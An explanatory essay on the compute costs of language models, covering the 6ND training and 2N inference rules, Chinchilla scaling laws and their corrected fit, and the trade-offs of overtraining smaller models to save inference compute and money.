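# Training Compute, Inference Compute and the Overtraining of Smaller Language Models

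## Why one training run takes so much more compute than one use of the model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. During training, a cluster of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), works through an enormous body of text for weeks or months and adjusts the network until its predictions improve. After training, the network stays fixed, and people send it questions, which it answers by generating text. Engineers call this second phase inference. Both phases consist of arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, and "compute" is the usual word for the amount of it.

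Training a language model takes billions of times more compute than generating one answer with it. But a popular model may give billions of answers, and together they can take as much compute as the training run, or more. Both facts follow from two short formulas.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and FLOP

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters of English per token for the Llama 3 models. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and their count, N, is the standard measure of the model's size. D is the number of tokens the model processes in pretraining, the long main stage of training on raw text. Text that the model processes twice is counted twice in D.

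Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94, about what the models discussed below reach, means the model typically gave that token a probability of about one in seven.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute here means the FLOP used in the final training run. Developers also use compute for experiments and failed runs, which they count separately as research compute.

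### The two cost rules

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which most of the parameters sit in large matrices, stacked in layers. To process a token, the model turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication, and one addition puts the product into a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so running one token forward through the model costs about

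2N FLOP.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out this count for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion FLOP per token for a forward pass. It runs one forward pass for each token of the answer it generates, and it must also process the tokens of the question.

Training begins with the same forward pass. It then needs a backward pass, which works from the last layer to the first and finds out how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Take a single matrix W with m rows and n columns. In the forward pass it receives an input x and produces y = Wx, at a cost of m × n multiply-and-add steps. In the backward pass the training program already has g, the sensitivity of the loss to each entry of y, and it must compute two things from it. One is the sensitivity of the loss to x, which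 the layer before needs; this is Wᵀg and takes m × n steps. The other is the sensitivity of the loss to every entry of W, which shows how to adjust the matrix; this is gxᵀ and takes m × n steps again. The backward pass therefore costs about twice the forward pass, or 4N FLOP. Forward and backward together come to 6N per token, and over D tokens to

C = 6ND FLOP.

Inference has no backward pass because nothing in the model changes.

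The 6ND approximation is close to a full count of the operations in training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the two for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND, and the match was closest for the largest model.

### What the rules leave out

The main omission is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the ones before it. These comparisons take arithmetic that grows with the length of the text while adding no parameters. In the count by Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds to each token's 2N a term of

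2 × layers × context length × width,

where the context is the text the model has in view and the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. They dropped the term because their contexts were short, 1,024 tokens in most runs. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the term amounts to about 260,000 FLOP per token for every token of context. At the 8,192 tokens on which Meta trained the model, that adds about 13% to the 16 billion FLOP of the basic rule. At roughly 61,000 tokens the attention term equals the basic cost, and at the 128,000 tokens that the later 3.1 version accepts it is more than twice as large. Hoffmann and colleagues count two products of this size per token, the comparison itself and a weighted sum that follows it, with no discount for the fact that early tokens have little text behind them. On their count the crossing point is nearer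 31,000 tokens. Either way, the 2N rule understates the cost of using a model on long documents by a factor of a few. That hardly matters when the quantity it goes into is a ratio of billions.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token through only some of them. For these models, N in both formulas is the number of parameters each token passes through, called active parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues mention the Switch transformer, with 1.7 trillion parameters, as a design that increases effective model size with comparatively little training and inference compute, though they add that the advantage seems to shrink for very large models. In a dense model, such as Llama 3, every token passes through all the parameters. Llama 3's developers say they chose a dense design for training stability.

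FLOP is also only a rough guide to machine time. Meta reports in its model card that training took 1.3 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 8B and 6.4 million for Llama 3 70B, each on more than 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the larger model took 8.75 times as much compute, but it took only 4.9 times as many GPU-hours. Each GPU averaged about 150 trillion FLOP a second when training the smaller model and 270 trillion when training the larger one.

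### Dividing one by the other

Training costs 6ND and one token of use costs 2N. The quotient is

6ND / 2N = 3D.

Training a model takes as much compute as running it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on, whether it has a billion parameters or a trillion. The same is true of a mixture-of-experts model, because the number of active parameters cancels when training compute is divided by inference compute per token.

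Four models show the range: DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and the smallest and largest models in the Llama 3 family. DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test whether Gopher was too large for its compute budget.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (6ND) | Compute per token (2N) | Ratio (3D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 9.0 × 10¹¹ |
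| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹² |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 4.7 × 10¹³ |

The two Llama models differ fiftyfold in size but have almost the same ratio of training compute to inference compute, because they were trained on almost the same number of tokens. Llama 3 8B took about a fifth more compute to train than Chinchilla, but it needs only about a ninth as much for each token it processes in use, because Meta trained a smaller network on more text.

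One token is a very small use, so the ratio falls as the task gets longer. For Llama 3 8B:

- one token takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and training took 4.5 × 10¹³ times as much;
- an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training took 4.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much;
- a run of 10 million tokens, in which the model works as an agent through a long series of steps, takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training took 4.5 × 10⁶ times as much.

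The last figure leaves out attention. If the agent works with contexts of about 60,000 tokens throughout, its run takes about twice as much compute and the ratio drops to a little over two million. Prompt tokens also count, so summarizing a 20,000-token report in 1,000 tokens uses 21,000 tokens. Even so, no single task of the kind people now give a model of this size takes nearly as much compute as training it.

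### Why training takes so many tokens

The backward pass accounts for only a factor of three in the gap between training and use. The rest comes from D, the number of training tokens, because a model must process trillions of tokens before it is useful, while a person using it needs hundreds or thousands.

One reason is that the developer does not know what people will ask, so it has to prepare the model for a wide range of requests in advance. About half of the Llama 3 training tokens covered general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is about 2.6 trillion tokens of code and 1.2 trillion of other languages. Someone who asks for a short Python function needs part of the code data and hardly any of the Portuguese, chemistry or history. Answering that request therefore takes far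 fewer tokens than training did, although a dense model still runs all its parameters on each token. Mixture-of-experts designs also reduce the work per token.

Diminishing returns are the other reason. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their final losses with a formula now known as the Chinchilla loss law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

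E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a network of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a finite amount of training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because β is so small, halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as many tokens, while halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

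With the numbers for Chinchilla, the law gives a size penalty of 0.08 and a data penalty of 0.16, for a total loss of about 1.94. For Llama 3 8B, the penalties are nearly reversed, at 0.17 for size and 0.08 for data, and the total is about 1.95. These calculations illustrate the law and are not measurements of the two models, which had different training text and tokenizers. The Llama calculation also extrapolates well beyond the data used to fit the law. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that the runs behind the fit had at most about 100 tokens per parameter, compared with 1,875 for Llama 3 8B, and that a law fitted only in that range overstates the benefit of extra text far outside it.

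The developer uses this large amount of compute only once. Training stores its results in the model's parameters, so every later use requires only forward passes.

### The compute-optimal mix of size and data

For a given amount of training compute, the equation C = 6ND fixes the product of model size (N) and training data (D), but not the balance between them. A developer can train a large model on less data or a small model on more data. The compute-optimal choice reaches the lowest loss for that training compute or, equivalently, reaches a given loss with the least training compute.

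The loss law shows where it lies. With C fixed, making N one per cent larger means making D about one per cent smaller. The first change lowers the loss in proportion to αA/N^α, and the second raises it in proportion to βB/D^β. At the optimum the two cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives an optimal N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and an optimal D that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Since α and β are similar, both exponents are close to one half, so model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate.

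Hoffmann and colleagues reached that result in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. Third, they fitted the formula above. These methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.73, which implied that ten times the compute should go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of its length.

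The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from the first two methods. In a table based on the first, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 1 trillion on 21.2 trillion. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, follows the rule exactly. It used roughly as much training compute as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

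Twenty tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. The fitted formula gives smaller models and more data. For a model of 67 billion parameters it gives 4.1 trillion tokens, about 61 per parameter, and for the Gopher budget it gives an optimal size of only 40 billion parameters. The uncertainty range reported for the exponent is just 0.001 wide, which is hard to reconcile with how far this estimate is from the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and re-examined those ranges. Meta fitted its own curve for Llama 3 and got 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its largest budget, or 41 tokens per parameter. The Llama Team also found that the loss curve becomes flatter around its minimum as budgets grow, so a moderate departure from the optimum raises the loss only slightly.

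### The square-root rule and overtraining

If developers keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed, the cost of use is tied to the cost of training. Write r for D/N. Then

C = 6ND = 6rN², so N = √(C/6r),

and the cost of one token in use is

2N = √(2C/3r).

Inference compute per token grows as the square root of training compute. With r = 20, it equals √(C/30), which for Chinchilla gives the 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP in the table. If training compute increases a hundredfold, the model is ten times larger and trains on ten times as much text, and each token takes ten times as much compute to process when the model is used. The ratio of training compute to inference compute per token therefore also grows tenfold.

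Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found the same pattern in language models published since 2012. The compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute, with considerable scatter. Some scatter is expected from the formula because r has varied a great deal. Gopher, for example, was trained on about one token per parameter, and it uses more than four times as much compute per token as a model with the same training compute and 20 tokens per parameter.

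Llama 3 8B is far below the 20-token line. At 20 tokens per parameter, its 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta instead trained a model of 8 billion parameters, which uses almost ten times less compute per token. In general, a model trained on r tokens per parameter falls below the line by a factor of √(r/20), which is 9.7 for Llama 3 8B, where r = 1,875.

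Overtraining means deliberately training a model on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. It is different from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new text. When Meta (2024) released the first Llama 3 models, it wrote that about 200 billion tokens would have been compute-optimal for 8 billion parameters, and that the model was still improving after 15 trillion, 75 times as many. Judged by training compute alone, this is wasteful, because a larger model could have reached the same loss with less. Meta acknowledged this but preferred the small model because it needs less compute for inference. Overtraining is now common. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, describe current releases as families of models whose smaller members are overtrained on purpose so that each query takes less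 compute.

Overtraining also raises the ratio 3D. At equal training compute, an overtrained model has processed more tokens than a compute-optimal model and uses less compute per token, so the ratio of its training compute to the compute for any one use is larger.

### One use, a lifetime of uses, and one moment

Training any model in the table takes many orders of magnitude more compute than using it once. But training often doesn't take orders of magnitude more compute than all the uses of a model over its lifetime combined.

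Sardana and colleagues write the lifetime total as

6ND + 2NT,

where T is the number of tokens, in questions and answers together, that the model processes between release and retirement. (They write it D with a subscript.) The two parts are equal when T = 3D. So the ratio that makes one use look negligible is also a break-even point: Chinchilla would have to process 4.2 trillion tokens for its use to cost as much as its training, and Llama 3 8B would have to process 45 trillion. For the latter that means 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. If 100 million people each asked for one a day, they would get there in 450 days.

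Whether a model's total inference compute exceeds its training compute depends on how much the model is used. Sardana and colleagues, citing sources from 2021 and 2022, say that demand for popular models can exceed billions of tokens a day. At one billion tokens a day, inference compute would take eleven and a half years to match training compute for Chinchilla, and more than a century for Llama 3 8B. At a hundred billion a day, it would take six weeks and fifteen months, respectively. Most models never have enough users to reach that level, and training remains the larger use of compute for them. For widely deployed models, Villalobos and Atkinson judged in 2023 that lifetime inference compute often greatly exceeds training compute. The comparison is harder for openly released models such as Llama 3, because anyone can run a copy and nobody can count all the tokens.

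A third comparison uses rates instead of totals. It compares the number of chips a developer is using to train new models at a given moment with the number serving users. The ratios above do not determine this one. A company that splits its chips evenly has a ratio of one, even if its current training run will use ten billion times as much compute as any single answer the other half is producing.

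The Llama Team trained the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 GPUs, each doing about 400 trillion FLOP a second. That totals 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, enough to train on 2.7 million tokens every second. Running the finished model takes about a third as much compute per token, so the same machines computing at the same rate could process 8.1 million tokens a second. Real serving is slower, because the model writes one token at a time and chips sit idle while data arrives from memory. Even so, a cluster large enough to train a model within a few months can later run it for hundreds of thousands of people at the same time.

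## How much extra training a smaller model needs to match a larger one

A model smaller than the compute-optimal one needs more training compute to reach the same loss, and the Chinchilla loss law can be used to calculate how much more. The smaller model has a larger size penalty, A/N^α, so the developer has to train it on more text to reduce the data penalty, B/D^β, by the same amount. The extra compute is modest for a model half the size and large for one a quarter of the size. A model somewhat smaller than a quarter of the size cannot reach the same loss with any amount of text.

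### Trading parameters for text

Call the size of the compute-optimal model N₀ and its number of training tokens D₀. A developer shrinks the model to a fraction s of N₀ and trains it on m times D₀ tokens. The size penalty grows by a factor of s^(−α) and the data penalty shrinks by a factor of m^(−β). For equal loss, their sum must stay the same:

(A/N₀^α) s^(−α) + (B/D₀^β) m^(−β) = A/N₀^α + B/D₀^β

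At the compute-optimal point αA/N₀^α equals βB/D₀^β, so the size penalty makes up β/(α+β) of the total penalty and the data penalty the rest. Putting in those shares removes A, B, N₀ and D₀ from the equation and leaves

m = [1 − (β/α)(s^(−α) − 1)]^(−1/β).

If a model's size changes by a factor of s and its training text by a factor of m, training compute changes by a factor of s × m. De Vries (2023), in *Go smol or go home*, derived the trade-off between model size and training text and showed that it is the same at every compute budget, so halving a model of 1 billion parameters takes the same proportional increase in text as halving one of 100 billion.

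With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, halving the model's size raises its size penalty by 27%. The size penalty was 45% of the two penalties combined and the data penalty 55%, so their total rises by 12%. To offset this, the data penalty must fall by 22%, which takes 2.4 times as many tokens because β is small. Training the half-size model on that many tokens takes 1.21 times the original compute.

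### The corrected exponents

Those published exponents came from a faulty fit. Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, examined it in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the data from a scatter plot that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, taking each model's size and training compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale had 256 steps, which limited the precision to about 0.01 in loss. They set aside five runs with unusually high losses, all with less than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240:

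L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The standard error is about 0.02 on each exponent. The size exponent is close to the published one, but the data exponent is much higher. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them; one of the lead authors confirmed this. Early stopping also explains why the published uncertainty range was implausibly narrow. Justifying a range that narrow would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

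The corrected fit puts the compute-optimal ratio near 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, whereas the published coefficients imply about 70. The estimate is still loose, because any ratio between 4 and 40 is compatible with the data for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its compute-optimal guidance held up.

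The table gives the result of the equal-loss formula for both pairs of exponents. All figures are multiples of what the compute-optimal model needs.

| Size | Training tokens (0.34, 0.28) | Training compute (0.34, 0.28) | Training tokens (0.3478, 0.3658) | Training compute (0.3478, 0.3658) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| 1/2 | 2.42 | 1.21 | 2.52 | 1.26 |
| 1/4 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 17.9 | 4.5 |
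| 1/8 | 807 | 101 | impossible | impossible |

A model with a quarter fewer parameters than the optimum needs almost no extra training compute, because near the optimum the harm from using slightly fewer parameters is nearly offset by the benefit of training on more data. Halving the model requires 21 to 26% more training compute. Below half size the two fits diverge, and at one eighth, one implies that the smaller model can match the larger one while the other implies that it cannot. Villalobos and Atkinson give an illustrative case close to the last row, in which a hundred times more training compute reduces inference compute by a factor of ten.

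Llama 3 70B was trained on 10.7 times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal. According to the loss law, it would match a compute-optimal model of about 180 billion parameters, with 39% of the parameters and about 1.6 times the training compute. The blog Educating Silicon, which made a similar table from the corrected exponents, put the equivalent model at about 260 billion parameters because it treated the increase in tokens per parameter as the increase in total tokens, m. Tokens per parameter increase by m/s, since the smaller model also has fewer parameters. Llama 3 8B, trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, would match a compute-optimal model of about 34 billion parameters, with 24% of the parameters and 5.3 times the training compute. These figures all come from the loss law, which was fitted to runs on different text from that used to train the Llama models.

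### The smallest size that can match

With unlimited text the data penalty vanishes, but the size penalty stays. A small model can therefore match a larger one only if its size penalty alone is no greater than the two penalties of the larger model together. In the compute-optimal model the size penalty is β/(α+β) of the total, so it can grow by a factor of (α+β)/β at most. The smallest possible size is

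s_min = (β/(α+β))^(1/α).

This is 9.7% of the compute-optimal size with the published exponents and 14.6% with the corrected ones.

The published coefficients give Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B almost the same loss. With the corrected coefficients, Chinchilla's two penalties add up to 0.157, while the size penalty alone is 0.173 for an 8-billion-parameter model. On that fit, no model of that size could match Chinchilla's loss on the text Hoffmann and colleagues used, however long it trained. The smallest model that could would need nearly 11 billion parameters.

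The estimates become meaningless well before model size reaches the limit where they become infinite, because they depend heavily on how the exponents are rounded. Educating Silicon calculates that a model at 15% of the optimal size would need almost 600,000 times the training compute, using exponents rounded to two decimals. With four decimals, the same formula gives about 10,000 times. De Vries puts the practical limit at around 30% of the optimal size, which he calls the critical model size and describes as a region of diminishing returns. By his figures, the extra training compute at that size is 100%, but with the corrected exponents it is about 160%.

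Moving each corrected exponent by one standard error, in any combination, leaves the estimated minimum size between 13% and 16% of the optimum. Putting the five discarded runs back into the fit raises it to 19%. A larger doubt concerns the form of the law, which adds the two penalties and so makes the effect of extra text independent of the size of the network. *Skaling* (2026) compares this with a formula that couples the two. On one collection of training runs, the coupled formula had less than half the error of the additive one when predicting the loss of longer runs, and about a third of the error for larger models, though it did hardly better on the most distant points. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula is fitted only to the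 lower-compute runs, its predictions for higher-compute runs get worse as the gap in compute grows. Some minimum size is plausible, since a network can store only so much, but placing it at a tenth or a fifth of the optimum is an extrapolation.

### Adding the tokens served

So far the smaller model has only cost more. It earns the extra training compute back in use, where every token takes a fraction s of the compute the larger model would need. A developer who expects to serve T tokens over the model's life therefore minimises

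6ND + 2NT

while holding the loss fixed. With λ as the multiplier for the fixed loss, the conditions for a minimum are

6D + 2T = λαA/N^(α+1)

6N = λβB/D^(β+1).

Multiplying the upper equation by N and the lower by D, and then dividing one by the other, gives

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β)(1 + T/3D).

The left side is proportional to how much the loss falls when the model gets 1% more parameters, and βB/D^β to how much it falls with 1% more training tokens. The bracket is lifetime compute divided by training compute. Adding 1% more parameters raises both training and serving compute by 1%, while adding 1% more training tokens raises only training compute by 1%. The extra parameters must therefore lower the loss more than the extra tokens do, by a factor equal to the bracket. If serving takes as much compute as training (T = 3D), that factor is 2. If nobody uses the model (T = 0), the bracket is 1 and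 the condition is the same as Chinchilla's.

A simple break-even comes from comparing two models of equal loss. The smaller one costs an additional 6N₀D₀(sm − 1) to train and saves 2N₀T(1 − s) in use, so it is ahead once

T > 3D₀(sm − 1)/(1 − s).

A model half the size of the larger one saves enough inference compute to offset its extra training after serving 1.25 × D₀ tokens with the published exponents, or 1.56 × D₀ with the corrected ones, where D₀ is the number of tokens the larger model was trained on. With the corrected exponents, a 35-billion-parameter replacement for Chinchilla, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, would use less total compute after serving about 2.2 trillion tokens, which takes 22 days at 100 billion tokens a day.

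A smaller model can beat the compute-optimal model and still not be the best choice. At T = 1.25 × D₀, a half-size model only matches the compute-optimal one, and a model of about 70% of the compute-optimal size beats both by nearly 6%. It follows from the condition above that each size is best only at a T considerably higher than the one at which it matches the compute-optimal model.

| Size | Ahead of the compute-optimal model from T = | Best size at T = |
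|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.3 to 0.4 × D₀ | 0.8 to 1.0 × D₀ |
| 1/2 | 1.25 to 1.56 × D₀ | 4.5 to 5.9 × D₀ |
| 1/4 | 7.5 to 14 × D₀ | 75 to 196 × D₀ |
| 1/8 | 340 × D₀, or never | 30,000 × D₀, or never |

The lower figure in each range comes from the published exponents and the higher from the corrected ones. Judged purely by FLOP, a quarter-size replacement for Chinchilla would therefore be the best choice only for a developer expecting to serve between about 100 and 270 trillion tokens.

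The developer has to choose N and D before training, when T is still a forecast. A wrong forecast wastes compute, but seldom a ruinous amount. Suppose the corrected exponents hold and a developer expects T to be 5.9 × D₀, and so trains a model half the compute-optimal size. If demand turns out ten times higher, lifetime compute is about 30% above what the best size would have needed, though still far below that of the compute-optimal model. Overestimating demand is worse. A developer who plans for the higher demand and trains a model 30% of the compute-optimal size, but then sees only a tenth of that demand, uses about 43% more compute than the best size would have needed and slightly more than the compute-optimal model would have.

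### The calculation by Sardana and colleagues

Sardana and colleagues, then at Databricks MosaicML, extended the Chinchilla law in this way to account for serving. They assume that demand depends on a model's quality, not its size, and measure quality by pretraining loss, though they note that a smaller model of the same quality may attract more use because it answers faster. Eliminating N from the conditions leaves an equation with two different fractional powers of D. They prove that this equation has no general closed-form solution, and solve it numerically with Newton's method.

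Their main example is a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. The best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. The larger model takes 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, on 1.56 trillion tokens, and 6.0 × 10²³ to serve. The smaller one takes 3.6 × 10²³ to train and 2.7 × 10²³ to serve, so the total falls by 28%. *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?*, a shorter account for practitioners by Sardana, Portes and Doubov, uses the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.1 times the data would save 17% of the compute.

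Using a smaller model gains little when demand is low. The best model for matching 7-billion-parameter quality while serving 100 billion tokens has 6 billion parameters and trains on 1.18 times as much data. More capable models need more demand to justify the same proportional reduction in size, because the baseline training data, D₀, grows with capability, and the number of served tokens, T, matters only relative to D₀.

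These examples use coefficients close to the published ones, with α = 0.336 and β = 0.283, which is why the 30-billion-parameter baseline has 52 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected fit, a compute-optimal model of that size is trained on only about 580 billion tokens. Repeating the calculation from this baseline, with the same 10 trillion tokens served, gives a model of about 11.6 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which uses about 43% less total compute. Shrinking a model requires more extra training compute under the corrected exponents, but the compute-optimal model also takes much less compute to train, so serving makes up a larger share of its total and there is more to save. The two baselines have different predicted losses, but each is what a developer would get by following the corresponding fit.

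### From compute to money

A FLOP in serving usually costs more than a FLOP in training, because the chips are idle for more of the time. During training, a GPU typically achieves 40 to 60% of its peak rate. It can process a prompt at a similar rate, since all the tokens are there at once. While it writes answers, with few requests at once, its utilisation can fall to about 1%. Sardana and colleagues therefore divide each part of the compute by its utilisation and multiply it by the price of a FLOP on the chip in question:

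6ND × C_tr/U_tr + 2N × C_inf × (T_in/U_in + T_out/U_out)

C is the price, U is the utilisation, and T_in and T_out are the numbers of tokens in prompts and answers. The calculation uses a utilisation of 50% for training and prompts and 1% for answers. It uses 70 prompt tokens and 215 answer tokens per request, the averages in a dataset of a million real chats. Training runs on GPUs at $1.50 an hour, and serving runs on a version with less memory at $1.10 an hour. Serving also uses parameters stored as 8-bit integers, which doubles the GPU's peak rate.

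On these settings, a served token weighs more than twelve times as much in dollars as it does in FLOP. The break-even for half size drops from between 1.25 and 1.56 × D₀ to around a tenth of D₀. The results for the same quality and demand look quite different in the two currencies:

| Quality of a compute-optimal model with | Tokens served | Best size by compute | Compute saved | Best size by cost | Money saved |
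|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50 billion | 0.63 billion | 9.1% | 0.33 billion | 50% |
| 7 billion | 200 billion | 5.4 billion | 2.6% | 2.9 billion | 34% |
| 13 billion | 1 trillion | 8.3 billion | 8.5% | 4.3 billion | 49% |
| 30 billion | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion | 16% | 8.6 billion | 58% |
| 70 billion | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion | 12% | 21.5 billion | 54% |

In the 30-billion case, the lifetime cost falls from $10.8 million to $4.5 million, and the smaller model trains on 12.1 trillion tokens, about 1,400 per parameter. With 2 trillion served tokens, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.3% more FLOP than the model that minimizes FLOP, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model. The served tokens are about half its training tokens, which makes little difference to the best model size if a FLOP costs the same in training and inference. Weighted by cost,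 the served tokens are equivalent to about six times its training tokens, and at that ratio a model roughly half the size is best.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% utilisation, which describes a server that handles few requests at a time. A busy provider can process many users' requests together and fetch the parameters from memory once for all of them, which raises utilisation and brings the result closer to the one measured in FLOP. The calculation also assumes that utilisation does not depend on model size, ignores any requirement on response time, and includes only one answer per request. Roberts and colleagues extend the law to repeated attempts at the same question.

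### Training at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Many of these recommendations lie far outside the range of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. To find out whether small models keep improving with more training data, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. All used the same transformer design, and none was trained on the same text twice. The highest ratio was 10,000 for the 150-million-parameter model, 1,000 for the next size up, 250 or 500 for models between 750 million and 2.5 billion parameters, and 20 for the 6-billion-parameter model, which had only one run.

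The loss kept falling for models of every size, although each further reduction took exponentially more tokens. Average accuracy on tests covering knowledge, common sense, reading, language and symbolic problems rose as the loss fell. The two were closely correlated, which supports using equal loss as a proxy for equal quality.

Sardana and colleagues take the missing plateau as a lack of evidence for de Vries's critical size, but it doesn't settle the matter. Under the loss law, a small model also keeps improving with more text, but its loss approaches a limit of E + A/N^α, which may be higher than the loss of the larger model it is meant to match. A test would have to show whether the small model's loss falls below that of a particular larger model, and how much compute that takes.

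They also refitted the scaling law, first to their runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then to those with at most 250, then 500, and finally to all of them. The first fit put the unavoidable loss E at only 0.17, which implies that more parameters and text could remove nearly all of the loss. The fit to all runs put E at 1.45 and gave flatter curves. For a model with 1 billion parameters, increasing the training text from 20 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.47 under the first fit and about 0.29 under the fit to all runs.

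With the same coefficients, the equal-loss formula puts the training compute for an eighth-size model at 1.8 times the optimum using the fit to ordinary ratios, and at about 6 times using the fit to all runs. Including long runs therefore more than triples the estimate, but 6 times is still far less than the 101 times, or impossibility, in the first table. Sardana and colleagues used different data and a different architecture, had 47 runs where Hoffmann and colleagues had over 400, and found that none of their curves fitted the longest runs of the smallest model. For a half-size model, their coefficients from all runs give 13% more training compute than the optimum, reasonably close to the 21 to 26% from the other two fits. The extra compute needed is therefore known fairly well for a half-size model but not for an eighth-size one.

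### Equal size and unequal speed

All of these calculations put inference compute at 2N per token, which is the same for any two models of equal size, but such models can differ a good deal in speed. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, found that response times differed by a factor of up to 3.5 between models of equal size. MiniCPM-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, was slower than Qwen2.5-14B. A GPU can do much of the work within one layer in parallel, but it has to finish each layer before it starts the next. Response time therefore rises in proportion to the number of layers, while in small models the width hardly affects it. As a result, a wide, shallow network answers faster than a narrow, deep one with the same number of parameters.

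They also object that the tokens a model will serve cannot be measured in advance, which makes the law of Sardana and colleagues impractical. Their alternative sets upper limits for parameters, training tokens and response time, and looks for the lowest loss within them. For this they add the shape of the network to the loss law:

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β)(1 + εR^γ)

R is the width divided by the number of layers, and ε and γ are fitted along with the other coefficients. If two models have the same R, the additional factor cancels and the equal-loss calculation doesn't change. If the developer also changes the shape to make the model faster, the factor gives the resulting increase in loss, which the developer would have to offset with more training text or more parameters.

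Bian and colleagues trained 63 models. They fitted their law to models of various shapes with 80 to 339 million parameters, trained on 1.6 to 12.8 billion tokens, and tested it on models with more than 1 billion parameters. Its predictions were within 1.2% of the measured loss, while the Chinchilla law's were off by 2.7 to 4.1%. When they left overtrained models out of the fit, both laws became much worse at predicting the loss of such models, and the Chinchilla law did worse than guessing the average. This agrees with what Sardana and colleagues found about fits made at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters.

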